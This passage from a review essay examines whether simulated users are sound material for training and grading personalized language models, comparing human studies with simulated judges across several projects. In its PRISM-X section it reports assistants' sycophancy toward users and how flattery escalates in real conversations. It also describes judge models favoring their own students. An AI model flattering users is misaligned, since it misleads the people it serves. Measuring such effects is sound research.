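Participants in the human study first chose between two answers to each of nine questions. They then saw 11 new questions, each with one answer from FSPO, adapted to their earlier choices, and one from a baseline model. Participants preferred FSPO's answer 68.2 percent of the time over one from Llama 3.2 3B, the model FSPO started from, and 72.3 percent of the time over one from a model trained to imitate answers in the same dataset.

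This is good evidence because the participants judged for themselves, and the researchers matched the answers for length, formatting and number of viewpoints, so FSPO couldn't win just by writing more. However, the statistical test treats every comparison as independent, although they all come from the same 50 people and 11 questions, so the true uncertainty is larger than the reported margin of about 2 points.

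The study still can't show that personalization caused the wins, because no participant judged answers adapted to someone else. Tests with simulated judges suggest that much of the advantage might come from something other than personalization. The table shows how often these judges preferred each method's answers to the starting model's.

| Method | Preferred to the starting model |
|---|---|
| Examples of the user's choices in the prompt, no training | 63.2% |
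| Training on pooled simulated preferences | 72.4% |
| FSPO with one example | 65.7% |
| FSPO with two examples | 69.3% |
| FSPO with four examples | 72.1% |
| FSPO with eight examples | 82.6% |
| FSPO with an inferred description of the user | 90.3% |
| Starting model, given the user's full profile | 90.9% |

Pooled training, which treats all users alike, achieved roughly two thirds of FSPO's advantage over an even split. With four examples or fewer, FSPO did no better than pooled training. Neither baseline in the human study had been trained to favor the dataset's preferred answers over its rejected ones, so most of the 68 percent could come from answers that almost everyone likes better. Including the pooled model as a third baseline would have done much to settle this.

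More choices per person clearly helped, and the gains hadn't leveled off at eight choices. More training labels per simulated user helped too. The win rate was 70.1 percent with a tenth of the labels, 69.5 with a quarter, 78.3 with half and 82.6 with all of them. Singh and colleagues call this increase monotonic, although the win rate dips slightly at a quarter of the labels, probably because of noise.

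The model writes the inferred description in the table during an optional step before answering. Training rewards descriptions that are close in meaning to the user's true profile. The scores suggest that these descriptions recover nearly everything in the profile, but the published example is less convincing. For the travel blogger, the model left out her blog and her dark humor and described a love of nature that her profile doesn't mention. When she asked about volunteering, it recommended community gardens and conservation work.

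### Would real data have done better?

Singh and colleagues didn't try the obvious alternative of training the same model on real people's choices and having participants compare it with the version trained on simulated users. They ran FSPO on PRISM, where it predicted 82.8 percent of held-out choices, against 61.7 percent for pooled training. But the appendix describes this as running the method on PRISM itself, so the result concerns learning from real data and doesn't test whether simulated preferences transfer to real people.

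The 82.8 percent is also surprisingly high. The other personalized methods described earlier mostly scored between 54 and 71 percent on PRISM, although the tests differed. Overlap between the examples and the test may explain the high score. PRISM participants rated up to four replies to their opening prompt, so if the examples include someone preferring reply A to B and B to C, the model could predict that they prefer A to C without having learned anything about their taste. The appendix gives too little detail to rule this out.

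PRISM-X, whose adapted assistant learned from real ratings, offers a rough comparison with FSPO. When participants chose either that assistant's first reply or the standard model's, they chose the adapted one about 59 percent of the time. FSPO's figure was higher, at 68 percent, but its participants got questions about things like travel and podcasts, while PRISM-X asked people about their values, controversial subjects and their wellbeing.

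Singh and colleagues deliberately left out value-laden questions because personalizing the answers might reinforce people's biases, and they considered recommendations harmless. This is a sensible precaution, but it means the best evidence for training on simulated users doesn't cover the disagreements that pluralistic alignment is mostly about. Training that helps an assistant recommend a cooking class to the right person may not help it discuss abortion the way that person wants.

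*PersonaForge* (2026) compares simulated users with real ones as training material, though for agents that carry out tasks. Training with simulated users beat training on recorded messages from real users by 4.7 percent on a combined score. The recordings were at a disadvantage because they couldn't react to the assistant, and continued with the next message even after a wrong answer that a real user would have complained about. The result supports using simulation when an assistant needs practice at conversation, but it doesn't show that simulated preferences are as good as real ones.

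### When more data makes predictions worse

*From 1,000,000 Users to Every User* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2025) presents AlignX, a dataset of 1.3 million examples. Its size can be misleading because its users are artificial, even though most of its text comes from real people on Reddit. A language model scores replies to a post on 90 qualities, such as agreeableness. The pipeline then takes two contrasting replies and labels one as preferred. To give this imaginary user a history, it searches for other replies and pairs that show similar qualities, regardless of who wrote them.

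The researchers trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. One reads the user's history and description directly. The other first converts them into a list of preferences, such as "high agreeableness", and uses only the list. The table shows each version's accuracy after training on 7 percent of the data and on all of it.

| Whose preferences | Reads the history, 7% of data | Reads the history, all data | Uses a list, 7% of data | Uses a list, all data |
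|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignX's own artificial users | 70.9% | 75.2% | 64.8% | 71.1% |
| Artificial users from *Personalized Soups* | 76.5% | 63.3% | 76.6% | 81.7% |
| PRISM participants | 76.7% | 68.2% | 52.4% | 55.9% |

With 14 times as much data, the version that reads the history got better at predicting AlignX's own users but 8.5 points worse at predicting real people. It was then barely ahead of an untrained Mistral model, which scored 66.9 percent on PRISM. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting. The version that uses a list improved on all three tests, but for real people it was still not much better than guessing.

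Even the good PRISM result may owe little to learning individual preferences. Li and colleagues found that most PRISM pairs reflected widely shared values, such as being friendlier or more empathetic. A model could learn these values from simulated users and then predict most real people's preferences fairly well without telling the people apart.

AlignX's scores on its own users should also be read with caution. Accuracy was 91.4 percent when the model got a written description of the user, but below 60 percent when it got only their past replies or choices. A language model had written each description by comparing the same two replies that the tested model then had to choose between. The description therefore nearly gives away the answer, which no real user's profile would do.

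### Which kind of variety matters?

A developer can vary the answers, the prompts, the detail in each profile, the number of profiles, or how much the users disagree. Most projects change several of these together, which makes it hard to tell which change helped.

Some of the clearest evidence that variety helps comes from varying the answers. Lee and colleagues trained versions of their model Janus on different parts of the Multifaceted Collection, and GPT-4 Turbo graded how well each version followed new stated preferences, from 1 to 5. The version trained on ordinary helpful answers scored 3.88. Training on varied answers, without the preferences that had produced them, raised the score to 4.01, and adding those preferences raised it to 4.17, so nearly half the gain came from varying the answers. Human raters also mostly favored Janus over other models, but they followed a scoring guide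 for each question and weren't asked which answer they liked.

Variety in the prompts is harder to create. *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) found that synthetic prompts had significantly less varied wording than human ones. *PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tried to fix this by rewriting existing prompts in the voices of 743,010 personas whose spelling habits, slang and languages differ. Rewriting made synthetic prompts more varied but real users' prompts somewhat less varied.

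Doan and colleagues then trained a model on several versions of the same conversations. Rewriting only the users' messages made the model worse at following instructions. When they also regenerated the assistant's replies to suit the rewritten messages, the model did as well on most ability tests as one trained on the original conversations. On real prompts, judges, mostly language models, preferred its replies. The experiment kept the requests fixed, so it tests variety in how people write, not in what they ask.

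Even when personas are representative of a population, the situations they are in may not be. The personas in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* closely matched their source population on age, education and region. But work took up 24 percent of the activities in their simulated weeks, compared with 6.5 percent for similar people in an American time-use survey, and travel took up 8 percent instead of 17. An assistant trained on these weeks would get a lot of practice at interrupting people while they work and too little at interrupting them while they travel.

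### Does a richer profile help?

More detail helps when it describes the behavior the simulation has to reproduce. Doan and colleagues compared four kinds of profile on 800 prompts. A language model judged whether each rewritten prompt matched the persona's style and kept the original request.

| Profile | Length in words | Style adopted | Request kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.1% | 99.8% |
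| One-line description | 13 | 5.5% | 99.8% |
| Profile with a description of writing style | 83 | 43.5% | 98.0% |
| Profile with detailed writing habits | 280 | 69.2% | 96.1% |

The one-line description had almost no effect because it didn't mention how the person writes. The longer profiles included that information, which probably mattered more than the extra words.

*Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (2026) reports a similar result for predicting which version of a web page would win more subscriptions. Accuracy was 80 percent with profiles that included people's past behavior and 30 percent with demographics alone. The predictions are about shoppers, though, and the comparison doesn't involve training an assistant.

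General background adds much less. Kambhatla and colleagues found that giving a generator a persona made its wording more varied, especially with larger models, but a finely detailed persona added no noticeable variety over a coarse one. This agrees with Yao's earlier finding that specifying an occupation produced most of the gain in the range of opinions. When *PersonaForge* removed its simulated users' connected memories, the trained agent's score fell from 80.3 to 78.9 percent. Removing their flaws and traits as well lowered it to 78.2. The total loss of 2.1 points is small for the amount of detail removed, and one component of the score had a margin of error of about 2.5 points.

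### How many personas are enough?

There is little evidence that more personas help, although projects often advertise how many they use. FSPO's scaling tests varied the number of labels per user but not the number of users, and AlignX varied the size of the whole dataset. Lee and colleagues compared one set of preferences per instruction with three, and the average score rose only from 4.14 to 4.17. That gain might have come from having three times as many training examples.

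*Hierarchical Multi-Persona Induction from User Behavioral Logs* (2026) comes closer to measuring where the gains level off. It trained a model to write personas from the activity records of 100, 300, 500 or 1,000 real users. The personas improved noticeably up to about 500 users and marginally after that. But the data also grew with the number of users, and the test measured the quality of the personas, not whether they predicted anyone's preferences.

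Changing what a model learns from the same number of personas can make a very large difference. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, an assistant decides when to interrupt someone with a suggestion. Without training, its decisions matched those of simulated users at 14 percent of the possible moments. Training it to imitate good responses from the 1,000 personas raised this to 39 percent. Also training it to identify which kinds of preference applied, such as timing or how much control the user wanted, raised it to 82 percent. The researchers note that this measure is tailored to their own categories of preference. Ratings of overall quality rose much less, from 0.80 to 0.86 and then 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1.

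The assistant was also tested on 34 people, who more often preferred its personalized responses to unpersonalized ones. This is encouraging, but the full system also adapts to feedback from its user, so the simulated personas may explain only part of the preference.

A few hundred well-chosen personas may therefore be enough for many purposes, though this is a guess from indirect evidence. The number of choices a user makes also limits how finely an assistant can distinguish that user from others. In FSPO's human study, nine choices between two answers could distinguish at most 512 kinds of people, however many personas the model had trained on. Extra personas could still teach the model what each pattern of choices usually indicates about a person, but asking a tenth question might help that person more.

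These experiments provide less evidence about realistic disagreement than about other kinds of variety. Lee and colleagues found that training on varied preferences still moved a model's survey answers away from the human distribution, though only about half as much as ordinary tuning did. FSPO picked many of its simulated users' preferences at random, yet real people liked the resulting assistant. Simulated disagreement may not have to be realistic to be useful for training, or it may have contributed little, and the assistant mostly learned to write answers that everyone prefers.

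One experiment could distinguish between these explanations. A developer could divide FSPO's 420,000 Roleplay examples among 150, 1,500 or 15,000 personas, keeping the questions and the total number of labels the same, and train a model on each version. Real participants would then compare answers adapted to their own choices with answers adapted to someone else's. If participants couldn't tell the difference, money spent on adding more personas would be wasted.

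## What goes wrong when simulated users both train and grade a model?

Most projects skip the experiment with real participants and let simulated users grade the model as well as train it. The grade then measures how well the model has learned to match the generator's predictions of what users with each profile prefer. Suppose the generator portrays plumbers as disliking congestion charges. A model trained on its labels learns to argue against the charges whenever the user is a plumber. When the same generator judges the answers, it picks those as better. Reserving some simulated plumbers for the test doesn't help, because the same generator produces their judgments.

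### How far the score can mislead

Suppose a set of preference pairs divides people evenly, and each simulated user makes the same choice as the real person 60 percent of the time. A reward model trained on the simulated choices matches them on 90 percent of new pairs. If its errors are independent of the simulator's, it matches the real person this often:

0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58

The first term covers pairs where the reward model agrees with a simulated user who is right. The second covers pairs where the model is right by accident because it disagrees with a simulated user who is wrong. The developer sees a score of 90 percent, but first-person agreement is 58 percent, and random guessing would give 50 percent.

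Simulated scores also make progress look larger than it is. When a reward model's agreement with the simulator rises from 80 to 90 percent, its agreement with real people rises only from 56 to 58 percent, and a perfect copy of the simulator would reach only 60 percent. These figures assume that the reward model is equally likely to depart from the simulator where the simulator is right and where it is wrong, which may not be true. At 90 percent agreement with the simulator, the reward model would match people 70 percent of the time if it departed only where the simulator was wrong, and 50 percent if it departed only where the simulator was right. Some helpful departures are likely when the simulated choices contain random noise that training averages out.

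The simulated test can also rank the worse model higher. Suppose a second reward model, trained on real people's choices, predicts those choices correctly 65 percent of the time and makes errors unrelated to the simulator's. It would match the simulated users' choices only 0.65 × 0.6 + 0.35 × 0.4 = 53 percent of the time. It would therefore score 37 points below the first model on the simulated test, even though it predicts real people better.

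### Why developers do it

PERSONA uses GPT-4 to write the answers, produce the labels and evaluate models. Castricato and colleagues give two reasons. First, if one model writes every answer, nobody can mistake a stronger model's better writing for a better fit to the user. Second, the same judges can evaluate every new method.

Reproducibility is a good reason to use simulated users for both training and grading if the question is whether an algorithm can learn varied preferences from examples at all. Training and test data should then come from the same source, and an algorithm that can't learn the preferences GPT-4 generates for 1,586 simulated people will probably struggle with real ones. Treating a high score as evidence about real people is a mistake. Castricato and colleagues warn that role-played feedback may not match real preferences, but they also present their simulated users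 as a way to assess alignment methods without human participants.

Personalized models are now usually graded without real users. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* counts 31 papers on personalization at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading language technology conference. Eighteen used datasets of synthetic users, 17 used language models as judges, and two ran studies with real end users.

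### One model, two kinds of judge

In a rough comparison, FSPO's win rate against the starting model was 82.6 percent with simulated users and 68.2 percent with real people. Singh and colleagues scored the simulated test with the same procedure that had labeled the training data, and this circular grading may explain some of the gap, though not necessarily all of it.

But the two tests also treated close calls differently. The simulated judge saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers dropped pairs where its choice changed. People saw each pair once, in random order. If the judge's choice had changed on 40 percent of the pairs, counting those as coin tosses would have lowered the score from 82.6 percent to about 70 percent. The people also answered only 11 questions. So the gap is a reason to suspect that circular grading inflated the score, but we can't determine from it by how much.

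The effect is easier to see in a newer project, *Same Verdict, Different Readers* (Wen, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which used several judges. The project trained a small model to rewrite fact-checking explanations for particular readers, each with a profile listing age, gender, education, news habits and style of thinking. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote four versions of each explanation, including a direct one and one in plain language, and Qwen3.8-27B played the readers and chose among them. The researchers then looked for pairs of readers who preferred opposite versions of the same explanation. This avoids PERSONA's problem, because the same text wins for one reader and loses for another. In a second round, Qwen ranked the model's own rewrites, and the model learned from those rankings.

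For the test, Qwen and two other judges, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash, played ten readers for each of 271 new claims. The table shows how often each judge preferred the trained model's rewrite, leaving out ties and comparisons where the judge's choice changed with the order.

| Compared with | Qwen, the training judge | GPT | GLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model before training | 97.7% | 97.8% | 93.1% |
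| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.8% | 94.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.8% | 55.1% | 57.4% |
| Its own rewrite for a random other reader | 80.7% | 65.6% | 77.9% |

Against GPT-6 Astra, the trained model won easily with Qwen as the judge but only narrowly with the GPT and GLM judges. The GPT judge might favor a model from its own family, but GLM is unrelated to Astra and gave almost the same result. Most of the lead over Astra therefore seems to depend on using the judge that had trained the model. The narrow win with GLM also leaves out the 34 percent of comparisons on which GLM reversed itself. Of all comparisons with Astra, the trained model won 38 percent and lost 28 percent.

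The GPT judge wasn't fully independent either, since GPT models had written and checked the explanations that the small model first learned from. This may be why it favored the trained model over Claude Sonnet 5 even more strongly than Qwen did. GLM, which was not used in the training, rated the two models nearly even.

The last row is a shuffled-profile control, and the model passed it with all three judges, so it clearly uses the profile, though the control doesn't show whether it does so correctly. In one published example, a simulated reader who scores low on careful deliberation and high on intuition gets a two-sentence explanation, while more deliberative readers get several paragraphs. That seems a reasonable guess about what these readers would prefer, but no real reader took part, and all three judges may have made the same guess. Wen and colleagues plan to collect human preferences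 next.

### Judges that favor their relatives

Language models can favor the output of models trained on their answers, even when no profile is involved. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a small "student" model on each set of answers, then had the three original models judge the students against one another.

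The preference leakage score measures how much better a student model does when its own teacher is the judge. If a student wins 62 percent of comparisons when its teacher judges and 38 percent when the rival student's teacher judges, its average is 50 percent. Its win rate with its own teacher is 24 percent higher than that average, so the score is 24 percent. The researchers found a score of about this size for GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral 7B, one of the two student models they used.

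The score stayed at 19 to 22 percent when the training answers came from a model that had itself learned from the judge. It fell to 8.9 percent when the judge was closely related to the teacher, as GPT-4 Turbo is to GPT-4o, and to 2.8 percent when the two were more distantly related. But close ties didn't always produce a bias. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed almost none when they judged each other's students and their own.

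The bias was also much smaller, at 5.2 percent, when the teachers supplied preference labels rather than answers to imitate. So a dataset in which simulated users only choose between answers may carry less of this bias than one like PERSONA, where the generator writes the winning answers.

Much of the bias seems to come from style. The judges couldn't reliably recognize their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained for the task identified the right student 82 percent of the time. When the researchers had another model rewrite the answers to remove their distinctive style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5 to 9.0 percent. Leakage was weakest on mathematics and stronger on subjective tasks such as writing, which is a problem for personalization because nearly every question there is subjective.

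A judge does not always rank models from its own family first. PERSONA's benchmark uses OpenAI models as judges, yet Llama 3 70B overtook every OpenAI model tested when each model had up to 16 attempts.

When the same model is used for training and grading, both stages share its taste in writing. If that model simulates users, the stages also share its assumptions about what a given person wants. Switching to another company's model for one stage should weaken the shared taste, but it may do less about the shared assumptions if both models have learned the same stereotypes, such as those about plumbers.

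### What real users noticed

*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* compares automated grading with the judgments of real users. Its research tool builds a profile from papers the user supplies and suggests ways to tailor each report. The researchers first evaluated it with simulated users based on computer scientists' published papers. A language model judge preferred the personalized suggestions to generic ones in 91 to 95 percent of cases, depending on which model wrote the suggestions. In an early trial, five real users liked both kinds at about the same rate, roughly 60 percent. The contrast is large, although five people is a very small sample.

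The researchers then interviewed 21 people who already used such tools and collected 1,044 judgments. Participants were satisfied with 73 percent of what they saw. Their complaints about the rest revealed nine common problems that the automated measures had missed. For example, some profiles took something true of one paper and applied it to all of a person's work, and some suggestions would have narrowed the report too much.

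Better instructions might not have fixed the judges. The researchers gave four language models a definition of each problem, but the models still predicted people's reactions no better than always guessing the majority response. A judge trained on many more reactions might do better, but some reasons for people's reactions don't appear in the text. For example, some participants turned down suggestions because they didn't trust the tool to carry them out.

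### When the simulated user also holds the conversation

In a live conversation, a simulated user can change the behavior it is supposed to grade. In PRISM-X, an automated grader scored the assistants' replies on scales from 1 to 10. Replies to simulated users scored 0.41 points higher than replies to real people for sycophancy, 0.85 higher for specificity and 1.25 higher for opinionatedness. Replies to the two groups were about the same length. Kirk and colleagues attribute part of the difference to how the simulated users talked. The simulated users flattered and agreed with the assistants far more than real people did, averaging 3.41 for sycophancy against 1.18.

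The conversations also developed differently. Each row below shows the predicted change in one side's sycophancy when the other side scored one point higher in the previous turn.

| Direction of influence | With real people | With simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| From assistant to user | +0.057 | +0.057 |
| From user to assistant | +0.151 | −0.084 |

In conversations with real people, flattery from either side tended to be followed by more from the other. With simulated users, the assistant instead became slightly less sycophantic after a flattering message from the user. These are statistical associations and may have other causes, but a developer who tested for sycophancy with simulated users could overestimate its average level and miss how it builds up with real people.

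Simulated users can also make an assistant look more competent. Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested this in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026). They used τ-bench, in which an AI agent handles customer requests for an airline and an online shop, and had 451 people play assigned roles in place of the simulated customer on 165 tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulated customers.

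The simulated customers were easier to deal with than people. They tended to give names and order numbers at once, and complained less when something went wrong. About 29 percent of people's messages were short, compared with 1 percent of GPT-4o's. An agent trained with such customers would get little practice at asking for missing information, and a test with the same customers wouldn't expose the weakness.

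The simulated customers' ratings were also inaccurate. GPT-5.1 overrated how humanlike the agent seemed by 55 percent of the rating scale, though it slightly underrated the task's success. Of the conversations that the benchmark's automatic check marked as failures, people considered 71 percent successful. More capable models weren't reliably better simulators, and four models specially trained to imitate people or play characters didn't close the gap with real people. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote GPT-5 mini's instructions to make it behave more like a person, some of its habits improved, but it resembled people less overall.

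Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that changing only the simulator can change an agent's score. The same GPT-4o agent succeeded on 67.0 percent of shopping tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulating the customer and 75.9 percent with Sonnet 4.5. Results from studies that use different simulators are therefore hard to compare.

They also had people attempt 18 of the tasks, sorted by how often the agent had succeeded in five simulated runs. The agent succeeded with 30.8 percent of the American participants on tasks where it had always failed in simulation, and with 39.0 percent on tasks where it had succeeded in 60 percent of the simulated runs. The first gap is probably exaggerated, since an agent that fails a task five times in a row may still succeed on the sixth try, but that can't explain the second gap.

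Errors like these can cancel out in an average. Across all six difficulty levels, the agent succeeded with 50 percent of simulated users, by design, and 45.2 percent of real American users, but the typical gap at a given level was 15 points. The average also hid differences between groups. The gap was about 12 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, who also had less success with the agent.

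### Safeguards

No single check covers everything that can go wrong, and most of the cheap ones still rely on a model's idea of the user.

| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Real users, kept out of training, judge answers for themselves | Wrong ideas about what people want, whatever their source | Small effects, if few people take part |
| A judge from another model family | Shared style and default preferences | Stereotypes common to several families |
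| Answers adapted to another profile | Gains that have nothing to do with the user | A consistent but mistaken reading of the profile |
| A benchmark checked by people | Bad labels and pairs that differ mainly in quality | What the actual users would have chosen |

*Personalized RewardBench* is an example of the last kind. It has 2,830 pairs of answers to questions from real users. In each pair, Gemini 3 Flash wrote the "chosen" answer to meet a list of the user's requirements and the "rejected" answer to avoid meeting them. Five people scored all the answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers had unsatisfactory ones rewritten. The chosen answers averaged about 4.9 for meeting the requirements, and the rejected ones about 1.5.

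This is a much better check than a simulated user's approval, but it measures third-person agreement, because the annotators were judging on someone else's behalf. The rejected answers were also slightly less helpful in general, scoring between 4.3 and 4.6 for helpfulness against about 4.9 for the chosen ones. That may help explain why models picked the right answer up to 76 percent of the time without seeing a profile. The best of these models was Gemini 3 Flash, which had written the answers. *Personalized RewardBench* therefore still needs a no-profile baseline and judges from other model families.

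A modest number of human labels can also correct an automated judge. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 wrongly favored models trained on its output 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly favored their rivals. Adjusting its verdicts with a separate set of examples cut this gap to 7.3 points. Neither paraphrasing the answers nor using a prompt meant to reduce the bias helped.

### When simulated grading is good enough

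Simulated grading works best for finding large differences between methods that have the same relationship to the judge. All three judges in the fact-checking study rated the trained model above its untrained version, and PRISM-X's simulated users reproduced the broad popularity of four assistants. Simulated grading also helps catch obvious failures during development, such as a model that ignores the profile or gives everyone the same answer.

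A test with simulated users can even be more sensitive than a human study. In the arithmetic above, two reward models that scored 80 and 90 percent with simulated users would score 56 and 58 percent with real people. The simulated test ranks them correctly and makes the small real difference easy to see, while detecting it reliably with people could take nearly 10,000 judgments of each model. But the ranking is only right if the models' errors are unrelated to the simulator's, or related in the same way, and a developer can't confirm that without asking people. This condition is least likely to hold when comparing a model trained on simulated choices with one trained on human choices.

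Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing many systems with simulators, then having people test a smaller set of tasks, including easy and hard ones, to see whether the ranking holds. The human test can be small if the question is simple. About 300 independent judgments would usually be enough to distinguish a reward model that agrees with people 58 percent of the time from one that performs at chance. At one to ten dollars each, roughly the range Lambert gives for human labels, they would cost 300 to 3,000 dollars.
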